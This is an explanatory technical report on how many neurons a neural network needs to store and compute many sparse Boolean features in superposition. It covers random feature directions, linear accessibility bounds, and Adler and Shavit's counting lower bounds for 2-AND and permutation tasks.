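# How many neurons are needed to compute many features in superposition

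## What does it mean to compute features in superposition?

An artificial neural network is a program built from layers of simple units called neurons. In superposition, a layer carries more separate facts about its input than it has neurons, so the facts have to share neurons. Storing facts this way takes fairly few neurons, but working out new facts from the stored ones takes more. This report examines how many neurons a network needs to compute a large number of new facts while all the facts, old and new, share neurons.

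### Neurons, layers and features

Each neuron has an activation, which is a single number. The neuron computes this number by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, summing the results, and adding its own constant, called a bias. In most of the networks considered here, it then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this step, two consecutive layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

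A layer with n neurons has width n. Its activations form a list of n numbers, and the weights between two such layers form a square table, or matrix, with n² entries. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training usually sets them, though in much of the theory mathematicians choose them by hand.

A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in this picture". Its value is 1 when the property holds, in which case the feature is called on or active, and 0 when it doesn't. Variables with only these two values are called Boolean. Any one text lacks most of the properties that texts can have, so a natural assumption is feature sparsity, which means that at most v of the m features are on for any input, with v much smaller than m.

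### Three features in two neurons

The obvious way to store m features is to give each its own neuron. A layer of n neurons can store more than n features if each feature instead has a direction, which is a list of n numbers. The layer's activations are then the sum of the directions of the features that are on. At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, so with more than n features, some directions overlap. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, reading along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is on.

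Suppose we have three features, A, B and C, and two neurons without a ReLU, so that activations can be negative. We represent the features by arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−½, √3/2) and C is (−½, −√3/2). To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of that feature's arrow and add the results. A feature that is on contributes 1 to its own reading and −½ to each of the others.

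| Features on | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions of −½ are interference. When at most two features are on, a threshold of ¼ still classifies every reading correctly. (The cases missing from the table follow by symmetry.) When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the two neurons hold the same values as when none are on, so no readout can tell those two inputs apart.

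Five features fit more tightly in two neurons, with their arrows spread evenly 72 degrees apart. A single active feature gives its neighbours readings of about 0.31, which a threshold of ½ still removes. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each has a reading of 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. This arrangement therefore works for v = 1 but fails for v = 2.

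Trained networks also produce these shapes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress sparse features into a narrow layer and then recover them. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon when each was active 5 per cent of the time. Their features took values between 0 and 1, and a ReLU on the output did the filtering that the threshold does here. Wider layers have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than the plane suggests, so roughly log m′ neurons can store m′ features.

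### Storing, passing on and computing

Storing features in superposition requires only that a readout exist for each feature. Passing them on unchanged requires little more. The next layer copies each activation from the corresponding neuron, so every feature arrives with the interference it already had. The number of features doesn't matter, because copying the activations doesn't require isolating any of them.

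Suppose instead that the network must output the features in a new order, so that the direction that used to represent feature 3 now carries the value of feature 7, and so on. This requires no new feature values, but copying the input no longer works. A matrix generally can't do the reordering exactly either. Where it sends n independent directions determines where it sends all the others, and with more than n features, some of those others need to go somewhere else. The network has to reorder the features approximately and then correct the errors.

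Computing a new feature means producing a value that no weighted sum of the existing features gives. The standard example is the AND of two features x and y, written x ∧ y, which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Any weighted sum r of x and y, with or without a constant, satisfies r(1,1) + r(0,0) = r(1,0) + r(0,1). For AND, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0, so the sizes of the errors in the four cases must total at least 1, and at least one error must be ¼ or more. The sum (x + y)/2 − ¼ has an error of exactly ¼ in every case, with values of −¼, ¼ and ¾ for zero, one and two features on.

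An error of ¼ is too large for further computation. Suppose a later layer needs (x ∧ y) + (z ∧ w). Adding the two approximations gives ½(x + y + z + w − 1), which doesn't depend on how the variables are paired. The result is the same whether only x and y are on or only x and z are, although the correct answer is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### One neuron per AND

A single ReLU neuron gets the AND exactly right. Give it a weight of 1 from each of the two features and a bias of −1, and it computes

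ReLU(x + y − 1) = x ∧ y.

The sum inside the ReLU is −1, 0 or 1 when zero, one or two of the features are on, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this naive solution as a baseline for better ones. It needs one neuron per AND, so m′ ANDs take m′ neurons. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons.

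This design doesn't need sparse inputs and has no interference, but it is very wasteful when inputs are sparse. If at most two features are on at once, at most one of those 499,500 neurons is active. Computing in superposition tries to avoid this waste by having each neuron help compute many ANDs.

Why so much attention to AND? Partly because familiar features seem to be made this way. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, give the example of a vision model that detects a car by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". There is also a mathematical reason: every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs of various numbers of inputs. For two inputs,

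- x OR y = x + y − (x ∧ y)
- x XOR y = x + y − 2(x ∧ y), where XOR means "exactly one of the two".

A network that has x, y and x ∧ y available can thus compute any Boolean function of x and y as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Functions of more inputs need ANDs of more inputs, and the number of terms can grow exponentially, so pairwise ANDs aren't enough to compute every function in one step. But a circuit can build larger functions from layers of two-input gates, provided each layer's errors stay small enough for the next layer to use its results.

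A definition of computing has to limit what the readout may do. Without a limit, one could say that a layer has already computed every AND of its stored features, because the readout could apply ReLU(x + y − 1) to the stored values of x and y. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni grant that this view has some merit, but point out that if a readout may be as elaborate as the language model GPT-3, everything GPT-3 works out by its last layer was already "computed" in its input. The lower bound in this report also depends on the readout being fixed before anyone specifies which ANDs are wanted. Otherwise, the choice of readout could account for part of the computation.

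### Two families of tasks

The results concern two families of tasks, and both fix where each answer must appear.

The **2-AND** problem has m Boolean inputs x₁, …, x_m and an ordered list of m′ different pairs of them. If the k-th pair is (i, j), the k-th output must be x_i ∧ x_j. Each list is a separate task. For example, with four inputs and the list (1,3), (2,4), (1,2), the network must output x₁ ∧ x₃, x₂ ∧ x₄ and x₁ ∧ x₂, in that order. The list can have at most m(m−1)/2 entries, the number of possible pairs.

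**Neural Permutation.** The outputs are the m inputs rearranged into a prescribed order, so m′ = m. Each order is a separate task, which requires only the rerouting described above and no logic.

The order of the outputs matters because later layers depend on it. If a later layer reads "wheels and windows" from output 5, a network that puts it at output 9 has computed a different function. The three pairs in the example can be ordered in six ways, which makes six different tasks, and the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of pairs. The lower bound relies on this growth, so it is weaker if the outputs may come in any order. Real networks may not need a fixed order. The requirement is more plausible between two layers whose weights are already fixed than in a network whose later layers can adapt to the order the earlier ones produce.

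### Upper and lower bounds

If we can prove that a particular network of 300 neurons does a task, then the task needs at most 300 neurons. This is an upper bound, and the network that establishes it is called a construction. Proving a lower bound means showing that no network of a stated kind, including designs nobody has thought of yet, can do the task with fewer than some number of neurons. Failing to train a smaller network doesn't prove a lower bound, because training may have missed one that works.

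A lower bound for a family of tasks applies to a design that can handle every task in the family by changing its parameters. Individual tasks can still be easy. For instance, Neural Permutation includes the permutation that keeps every feature in its place, and copying solves that task using nothing beyond storage.

Both kinds of bound usually describe growth rather than exact counts, in a standard notation:

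- f = O(g) means that f grows at most as fast as g: beyond some size, f is no more than a constant times g.
- f = Ω(g) means that f grows at least as fast as g, again up to a constant.
- f = Θ(g) means both at once. The number of pairs, m(m−1)/2, is Θ(m²).
- A tilde, as in Õ(g), also ignores powers of the logarithm, so √m′ · log m′ is Õ(√m′).

Two bounds that agree up to the logarithmic factors hidden by the tilde may still be far apart for a network of realistic width. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and the square of that logarithm is about 400, while the square root of a million is only 1,000.

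### Where the question came from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, mainly studied how networks store features, but they included one test of computation, in which small networks learned to output the absolute value of each sparse input. Two ReLU neurons per feature can compute this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the trained networks put such circuits in superposition.

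In January 2024 Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the computing problem in general form, in what they called lightly edited private notes. They asked how narrow a single layer could be and still compute the AND of every pair of its input features, a task now called the universal AND. They and Lawrence Chan developed part of the notes into the paper by Hänni and colleagues, which distinguishes superposition that only carries information through a bottleneck from superposition that helps with the computation itself.

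Evidence from training has arrived more slowly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, still describe computation as the poorly understood part of the subject. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. When they used the fourth power of the errors as the loss, which penalises large errors more heavily than the usual square, the network learned a solution that appears to compute all 100 outputs in superposition.

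All of these results show what networks can do. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved the first lower bounds in a September 2024 paper, revised in February 2026. They showed that a network able to compute every 2-AND or Neural Permutation task with m′ outputs needs Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons per layer, assuming square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. They also constructed networks that compute these tasks with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons when only a fixed number of inputs are on at once. Storing the same m′ outputs without computing them can take as few as O(log m′) neurons.

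## How many features can n neurons store?

Roughly log m neurons can store m features if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular to one another and only a fixed number of features are on at once. The directions can be chosen at random.

### Random directions

We can give each feature a direction, which is a list of n numbers, by flipping a coin to decide whether each number is 1/√n or −1/√n. Every such direction has length 1. The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each product is equally likely to be 1/n or −1/n, so most of the sum cancels and a typical overlap is about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons.

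Some pairs will overlap more than this, and there are nearly m²/2 pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, limits the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ to 2e^(−nμ²/2). Adding this up over all the pairs gives

chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ ≤ m² e^(−nμ²/2).

The right side falls below 1 once n exceeds 4 ln m / μ², where ln is the natural logarithm. Some choice of coin flips must then succeed, so a suitable set of directions exists. Equivalently, m directions in n dimensions can have overlaps no larger than about 2√(ln m / n). *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) derives this scaling for a family of methods that represent data as long random lists.

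If at most v features are active, a threshold of ½ classifies every feature correctly when the overlap bound μ is below 1/(2v), as Thomas and colleagues also show. An inactive feature has a reading of at most vμ, which is then below ½, and an active one has a reading of at least 1 − (v−1)μ, which is then above ½. Substituting μ = 1/(2v) gives about 16v² ln m neurons. For fixed v this is O(log m), so n neurons can store about e^(n/(16v²)) features, which is exponential in n. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) contrast this storage capacity with the much smaller number of features that n neurons can compute.

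Suppose there are a million features, of which at most five are active at once. The overlaps must stay below 0.1. If we accept a 1 per cent chance that the random directions fail, the formula gives 200 × (2 ln m + ln 100), or 6,448 neurons, which is about 155 features per neuron. With ten active features instead of five, the number of neurons rises to 25,789. With five active features out of a billion, it is only 9,211. With five out of 1,000, the formula gives 3,685 neurons, but 1,000 would be enough if each feature had its own.

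### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on superposition usually justify exponential storage by citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about mapping points into fewer dimensions. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (Larsen and Nelson, 2014) gives its standard form. For any N points and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a map into O(ε⁻² log N) dimensions that multiplies every squared distance between points by a factor between 1−ε and 1+ε. This number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many the points started in. A random matrix drawn without looking at the points works.

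Applying the lemma to the origin and m features that each have their own dimension gives nearly perpendicular directions. The map keeps each feature's distance from the origin close to 1, so the new directions have length close to 1. It also nearly preserves the distances between features, so the new directions overlap by at most 2ε.

Could a cleverer map avoid the logarithm? Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled how many dimensions the lemma needs. When the points start in enough dimensions, the answer is the smaller of N−1 and log(2 + ε²N)/ε², up to a constant factor. For fixed ε this still grows as log N. (The language model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the construction behind the proof.)

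The lemma also shows how much narrower the layer can be with a stronger decoder. We can apply it to the active sets instead of the features, where an active set is a list of m zeros and ones with at most v ones. The logarithm of the number of such lists is about v log(m/v), so O(v log(m/v)) dimensions are enough to distinguish them all. A decoder could then compare the layer's activations with those of every active set and pick the closest match. The width now grows with v instead of v², but a single weighted sum no longer recovers a feature.

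### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970, is a similar way of storing a set using only bits. Each feature gets a few random positions in a row of n bits. To store a set of active features, we write a 1 in each of their positions. We then read a feature as active if all its positions hold a 1. This never misses an active feature, but an inactive one looks active if the active features cover all its positions. Overlapping features don't add up as they do in neurons, because a bit that is already 1 stays 1.

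If v features are active, keeping the chance of a false alarm at p for each inactive feature takes about 1.44 v log₂(1/p) bits. If five of a million features are active, about 192 bits give at least a 99 per cent chance of no false alarms.

Ruling out false alarms for every possible active set takes many more bits. The problem is a form of group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples into pools and a pool tests positive if any sample in it is infected. The pools correspond to bits and the infected samples to active features. According to *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (2026), a laboratory that must fix all its pools in advance and never make an error needs at least on the order of v² log m / log v tests, unless testing every sample separately takes fewer. About v² log m tests are enough.

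### The information minimum

No method of storage can use fewer bits than it takes to tell the possible active sets apart. With at most v of m features on, the minimum is

log₂ [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,v)] bits,

where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j features from m. When v is much smaller than m, this is on the order of v log(m/v). A million features with at most five on have about 8 × 10²⁷ possible active sets, so storing one takes at least 93 bits.

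Turning bits into neurons requires an assumption about precision, because a single activation with unlimited precision could hold the whole active set in its digits. Shi and colleagues assume that activations lie between −R and R and that distinguishable values are at least δ apart. Under that assumption, n neurons can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ⁿ messages. If each neuron has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits, the 93 bits need at least 12 neurons. The coin-flip design doesn't rely on unlimited precision, since each of its activations takes one of only 2v+1 values. So for fixed v and fixed precision, the minimum number of neurons needed for storage is on the order of log m.

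### Linear representation and linear accessibility

There is a large gap between 12 neurons and 6,448. Much of it comes from the simple readout, which uses one fixed weighted sum per feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, isolate this cost by separating two properties that researchers often treat as one:

- Linear representation is the arrangement used so far, in which the activations are a weighted sum of fixed feature directions.
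- Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed list of weights, called a probe, whose weighted sum of the activations gives the feature's value to within ε.

The distinction matters because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature is linearly accessible, that neuron can use it directly. Otherwise the network has to do more computation first.

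If features only need to be represented linearly, O(v log(m/v)) neurons suffice. This is a classical result of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements. The decoder picks the feature values that would produce the observed activations and have the smallest sum of absolute values. It recovers the values exactly without the exhaustive search over active sets, but it must solve an optimisation problem for every input.

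Storing features takes more neurons if they must also be linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error ε and v not too large compared with m, O(v² log m) neurons suffice and Ω((v²/log v) · log(m/v)) are necessary. The number of features can still be exponential in n, but the number of neurons needed now grows almost as the square of v, the number of features active at once.

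The lower bound still holds if the probe has a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for yes-or-no features whose readings only need to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a probe with a ReLU can separate "on" from "off", a threshold on the original weighted sum can too.

### Why linear accessibility costs v²

The proof has to cover every possible design, including those in which a feature's probe differs from its direction. For example, adding a large shared vector to all the directions and a different, nearly perpendicular one to all the probes makes the directions point almost the same way but keeps the readings accurate. A proof that only counted nearly perpendicular directions would not cover this design.

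Garg and colleagues look instead at an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j, when on, adds to the reading for feature i. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others are interference. All the information passes through n neurons, so the table has rank at most n, meaning that at most n of its rows are linearly independent. A table with no interference would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. How much interference is needed to lower the rank to n?

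A simple inequality gives most of the answer. For any square matrix, the square of the sum of the diagonal entries is at most the rank times the sum of the squares of all the entries. If the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others have size at most μ, then

m² ≤ n(m + m²μ²), so n ≥ 1/(μ² + 1/m).

For large m, this is about 1/μ². Setting μ = ε/v gives n ≥ v²/ε², which is where the square comes from. Garg and colleagues use a sharper theorem by Noga Alon, which raises the bound to the order of log m / (μ² log(1/μ)).

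This only proves that too few neurons force at least one entry above ε/v, and one such entry needn't spoil a reading. To spoil it, v of them must lie in the same row and have the same sign. The rest of the proof finds them:

1. Suppose n is below the claimed bound. Apply Alon's theorem to every group of g = m/(4v+1) features. Each group must contain a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/v.
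2. Draw a point for each feature and a line between each such pair. Every group of g points then contains a line. By Turán's theorem, which limits how few lines such a drawing can have, there are at least m²/(2g) − m/2 of them.
3. Each line accounts for at least one large entry in the table. The average row therefore has at least m/(2g) − ½ = 2v large entries, and some row has at least that many.
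4. At least v of the large entries in that row have the same sign. Turn on exactly those v features. The feature being read is off, but its reading is more than ε away from 0.

This contradicts the assumption that every reading is accurate, so n can't be that small.

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about log v. Designs better than random ones close part of this gap. Larsen and Nelson point out that Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes give directions with overlaps of at most μ in O(1/μ²) dimensions when μ is as small as a fixed power of 1/m. So if v grows as a small power of m, O(v²) neurons are enough, which matches the lower bound.

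### One active set or all of them

Garg and colleagues require the readings to be right for every possible active set. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less: fix one active set, then choose the directions at random, and require all m readings to be right with high probability. Without noise, the chance that any reading is off by ε or more is at most δ if

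n ≥ (2v/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of neurons needed grows with v, the number of active features, instead of v². Each active feature contributes about 1/√n to an inactive feature's reading, with a random sign. These contributions partly cancel, so their total is typically about √(v/n). In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total grows in proportion to v.

With a million features, five active, ε = ½ and δ = 1 per cent, Vompa's formula gives 765 neurons. The readout is still one weighted sum and a threshold for each feature.

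The guarantee for a single input assumes that the active set is chosen first and the directions are then chosen independently of it. The worst-case guarantee must hold even when the active set is chosen after the directions. *Group Testing* (2019) describes the corresponding requirement in group testing as an adversary who studies the design and then picks the infected samples to defeat it. If each of the 8 × 10²⁷ possible active sets has at most a 1 per cent chance of failing, the expected number that fail is at most 8 × 10²⁵, so an adversary could still have many to choose from.

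Vompa's formula also gives the v² scaling if we require it to cover every active set. δ must then be smaller than 1 divided by the number of active sets, so ln(1/δ) is at least about v ln(m/v). The formula already contains a factor of v, so the width is of order v² log m. In the example this is 3,337 neurons, fewer than the earlier 6,448 because the calculation now allows for cancellation between contributions.

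| Requirement, for a million features | Neurons for v = 5 | Neurons for v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information minimum at 8 bits per neuron, any decoder | 12 | 23 |
| 99% chance of correct linear readings for one given active set | 765 | 1,530 |
| 99% chance that the directions work for every active set | 3,337 | 11,374 |

The first row is a lower limit that a practical design may not reach, while the other two are widths that are certainly sufficient.

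The relevant guarantee for a trained network depends on its inputs. A language model mostly processes ordinary text, so occasional misreadings on strange combinations of features may do little harm, which favours the per-input figure. But Vompa's proof assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. The simulations behind the paper, with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons, also mostly used random directions, and their failure rates were close to the predicted ones when failures were rare. Training can place features that often occur together in similar directions or keep them well apart, so a real network could do better or worse than the formula predicts on the inputs it receives.

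## Why does computing many features require many parameters?

A network with 10 bits of parameters has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so it can compute at most 1,024 different functions. It can't compute every task in a larger family, whatever its design. Adler and Shavit base their lower bound on this count. Each of the m′! orderings of a list of m′ ANDs is a separate task, so specifying one takes log₂(m′!) bits. Most of their proof deals with the harder case, where the network may get some answers wrong.

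### Parameter-driven algorithms

The bound covers a very general kind of procedure. For a family F of functions, a parameter-driven algorithm consists of one fixed procedure T and a string of bits P(f) for each function f in the family. Given the string and an input u, the procedure must return the value of that function:

T(P(f), u) = f(u).

T is the same for every function in the family, so only P(f) can determine which function is computed. For a neural network, T includes the number of layers, the activation function, the encoding of the inputs and the readout. P(f) contains the weights and biases that vary from task to task. A weight matrix that is the same for every task is part of T, so it is not counted in P(f).

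T can be any function, even an enormous table. It doesn't have to be a neural network or run in a reasonable time. The bound therefore holds for every activation function and any number of layers, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. The bound also holds no matter how someone finds P(f), so a better training method can't get around it.

The only real restriction is that T can't change with the task. If a readout differs from task to task, its bits therefore count as part of P(f). Otherwise, the readout could do all the reordering in Neural Permutation by itself.

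### Parameters as a message

Adler and Shavit present the count as a message from Alice to Bob. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a number from 1 to 6. They have already agreed on T and numbered the six tasks that arise from ordering the pairs (1,3), (2,4) and (1,2). Alice sends Bob the parameter string for the task with her number. Bob runs T with that string on three test inputs, each with two features on, and notes which output comes on.

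| Alice's number | Order of the outputs | Output for features 1 and 3 | Output for features 2 and 4 | Output for features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3), (2,4), (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (1,3), (1,2), (2,4) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (2,4), (1,3), (1,2) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | (2,4), (1,2), (1,3) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | (1,2), (1,3), (2,4) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | (1,2), (2,4), (1,3) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No two rows give the same three results, so Bob can work out the order and hence Alice's number. If all the parameter strings have the same length, the shortest length that works is three bits. There are only four two-bit strings, so two of the six tasks would share a string, and T would do the same thing for both and get at least one wrong.

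The same argument works for any family. Bob runs T on every possible input and writes down the results. Two different functions differ on at least one input, so his list matches only one function in the family. Alice can therefore send any of |F| messages, where |F| is the number of functions in F, and strings of a fixed length L allow only 2^L messages. It follows that

L ≥ log₂|F|.

Bob might need longer than the age of the universe to run all the tests, but this doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only how much information the string carries.

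### What "almost all" means

If a network has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter, all its parameter strings have the same length, so the inequality applies exactly. Adler and Shavit also allow strings of different lengths in their theorem, and conclude that almost all functions in the family need at least log₂|F| bits. This is slightly too strong if taken literally. Alice could use the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and 10 for the six tasks. Each has at most two bits, although log₂ 6 is about 2.58, because the string's length also carries information.

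The theorem becomes exact with a small allowance. This follows from a lemma in *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)* (Vitányi, 2009). Only 2^k − 1 strings are shorter than k bits, so at most that many functions can have strings that short. If k is log₂|F| rounded down to a whole number, minus an allowance of δ bits, then less than a fraction 2^(−δ) of the functions can have strings shorter than k bits. With δ = 20, this is less than one function in a million. An allowance of 20 bits makes no practical difference for families that need millions of bits.

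Vitányi's lemma concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Most orderings of a million items have no description much shorter than a full list, but "from first to last" describes one of them completely. Similarly, T could reserve a one-bit string for one particular task. The theorem limits how many tasks can have short strings, but any given task may have one.

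### From orders to bits

The product m′! = 1 × 2 × … × m′ has m′ factors, none of them larger than m′, so log₂(m′!) is at most m′ log₂ m′. At least half of the factors are m′/2 or more, so log₂(m′!) is also at least (m′/2) log₂(m′/2). Together these give

log₂(m′!) = Θ(m′ log m′).

For actual numbers we can use Stirling's formula, which approximates m′! by √(2πm′) · (m′/e)^m′. Taking logarithms gives

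log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′ + ½ log₂(2πm′).

With a million outputs, the three terms are 19,931,569, 1,442,695 and 11, so the parameters need about 18.49 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, this is at least 2.3 million parameters. (How many neurons it takes to hold them depends on how the network arranges its weights.)

Each output needs an address, and an address in a list of a million positions takes about 20 bits. The average is lower, about 18.5 bits per output, because two outputs can't have the same address, so fewer positions are left for the later ones.

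This bound can't be raised for parameter-driven algorithms in general, because T could contain a numbered list of all m′! orders, and P(f) could be the number of the order wanted, which takes log₂(m′!) bits, rounded up. A real network will usually need more, since many settings of its parameters compute the same function. For instance, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. A hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can be arranged in 1,000! equivalent ways, which wastes about 8,500 bits. But a square matrix with 1,000 rows and 8 bits per entry holds 8 million bits, so this particular redundancy wastes only about 0.1% of them.

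Every task in the family uses the same ANDs, and the rules for computing them can be included in T without adding to the bit count. The bits specify where each answer goes, which is why Neural Permutation, which involves no logic, has the same lower bound as 2-AND. A single fixed task is a family of one, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if computing the task takes many neurons.

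### Random and permanent mistakes

Trained networks make mistakes. Whether a network that is allowed to make mistakes needs fewer parameters depends on the kind of mistake.

The bound for error-free algorithms still applies if T makes new random choices on every run and gives the right answer for each input with a probability above ½. Alice doesn't have to send anything extra, because Bob can run T many times on the same input and take the most common answer. If each run is right with probability ¾, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 148 runs per input are enough for a million inputs, with at most a 1 per cent chance that any of the majority answers is wrong.

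Permanent mistakes are harder to handle, because repeating the run gives the same wrong answer. Adler and Shavit fix a set U of test inputs and call an algorithm ε-correct if, for every function in the family, it gives the right answer on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs in U.

The bound of log₂|F| bits can now fail completely. Suppose U contains 1,000 inputs and the family contains a million functions. They all return 0 on the first 999 inputs, and function number j returns j on the last one. Specifying one of these functions takes about 20 bits. But a procedure that always returns 0 is right on 99.9 per cent of the inputs for every function in the family, so the family needs no parameters when ε = 0.001.

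The family is large, but its members are nearly identical. A useful bound has to count functions that differ on many inputs, so Adler and Shavit call a set of functions β-robust if any two of them differ on more than a fraction β of U. In their second theorem, they prove that if F contains a β-robust set with β ≥ 2ε, and ε is below ½, then almost all functions in that set need at least as many bits as it takes to identify one of its members, with the same small allowance as in the error-free case. Shi and colleagues point out that "almost all" now refers to the robust set, not the whole family.

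### Finding the nearest function

β has to be 2ε because T can be within ε of two functions that differ on a fraction 2ε of the inputs. For example, if Neural Permutation has ten outputs and is tested on the ten inputs that each have a single feature on, an ε of 0.1 allows T one mistake. If two permutations f and g are the same except that g swaps two of the outputs, they differ on two inputs. T can match f on one of these inputs and g on the other, which makes it right on nine of the ten inputs for both permutations. One parameter string can then serve both, so Bob can't tell which one Alice meant. This T sends two inputs to the same output, so it isn't computing a permutation, but the definition doesn't forbid that.

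If f and g differ on three inputs, no single procedure can be ε-correct for both. A procedure that makes at most one mistake on f makes at least two on g, which is more than ε-correctness allows.

In general, let f* be the function that Bob obtains by running T on all the test inputs.

1. T is ε-correct, so f* differs from Alice's function f on at most ε|U| inputs, where |U| is the number of test inputs.
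2. Any other function g in the robust set differs from f on more than 2ε|U| inputs.
3. On at least the difference between these two numbers, f* agrees with f while f differs from g. So f* differs from g on more than ε|U| inputs.

The function in the robust set nearest to f* is therefore always f, so Bob can choose it and recover the message despite the mistakes. The earlier count therefore applies to the robust set.

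Error-correcting codes use the same idea. The sender uses only codewords, which are sequences of symbols that differ from each other in many places. If some symbols get damaged on the way, the receiver picks the codeword nearest to the sequence that arrived. Here the codeword for f is the list of f's values on all the test inputs, and the permanent mistakes correspond to the damaged symbols.

### How many permutations differ enough?

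We still need to find a large robust set. For Neural Permutation, we can build one greedily. We start with all m′! permutations, keep any one of them, and discard the others that differ from it on at most 2εm′ inputs. We repeat this with the remaining permutations until none are left. Any two of the permutations we kept differ on more than 2εm′ inputs.

We can limit how many permutations each step uses up. To obtain one that differs from the chosen permutation on at most 2εm′ inputs, we first pick 2εm′ inputs and then rearrange their outputs among them in any way. There are C(m′, 2εm′) · (2εm′)! ways to do this. Some permutations come up more than once, but overcounting only makes the final bound weaker. So the number of permutations we keep is at least

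m′! / [C(m′, 2εm′) · (2εm′)!] = ((1 − 2ε)m′)!.

In the example with ten outputs, each step uses up at most C(10,2) · 2! = 90 permutations, and 10!/90 = 8! = 40,320.

For any fixed ε below ½, the logarithm of ((1 − 2ε)m′)! is still Ω(m′ log m′), so permanent mistakes lower the bound without changing its growth rate. With a million outputs and ε = 0.1, the bound is log₂(800,000!), or 14.53 million bits, compared with 18.49 million when no mistakes are allowed.

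Known improvements on the greedy method are small. Coding theorists study sets of permutations that differ in many places, called permutation codes, and call the size that the greedy method guarantees the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. *Asymptotic Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound on the Size of Permutation Codes* (Tait, Vardy and Verstraëte, 2013) starts from the exact number of permutations near a given one. Using that number here in place of the overcount above would add less than 2 bits. The paper then proves that larger codes exist, by a factor proportional to the length of the permutations, if the required distance is a fixed fraction of that length below one half. For a million outputs, this adds about 20 bits plus a constant.

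Even the best possible robust set would improve the bound only slightly. With ε = 0.1, any two of its permutations agree on fewer than 800,000 inputs, so no two assign the same outputs to all of the first 800,000 inputs. There are 1,000,000!/200,000! ways to assign outputs to those inputs, so the bound can't exceed 15.26 million bits.

### A more direct count

We get a better bound by leaving out the robust set and counting the permutations that a single parameter string can work for. A string works for a permutation only if T, given that string, agrees with the permutation on at least (1 − ε)m′ inputs. There are C(m′, εm′) ways to choose (1 − ε)m′ inputs on which they agree. The permutation must match T on those inputs, and it can map the other εm′ inputs in at most (εm′)! ways. One string therefore works for at most m′!/((1 − ε)m′)! permutations, so covering all m′! of them takes at least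 ((1 − ε)m′)! strings.

This replaces 2ε with ε, which raises the bound at ε = 0.1 from 14.53 to 16.50 million bits. The bound can't be improved much further. If the parameters record the correct outputs for the first 900,000 inputs and T guesses the rest, the result is ε-correct and takes 16.97 million bits. The table gives the corresponding figures for other error rates, in millions of bits for a million outputs.

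| Permanent mistakes allowed | Lower bound from the greedy robust set | Lower bound from the direct count | Enough for some algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.49 | 18.49 | 18.49 |
| 10% | 14.53 | 16.50 | 16.97 |
| 25% | 8.74 | 13.56 | 14.37 |
| 40% | 3.23 | 10.65 | 11.62 |

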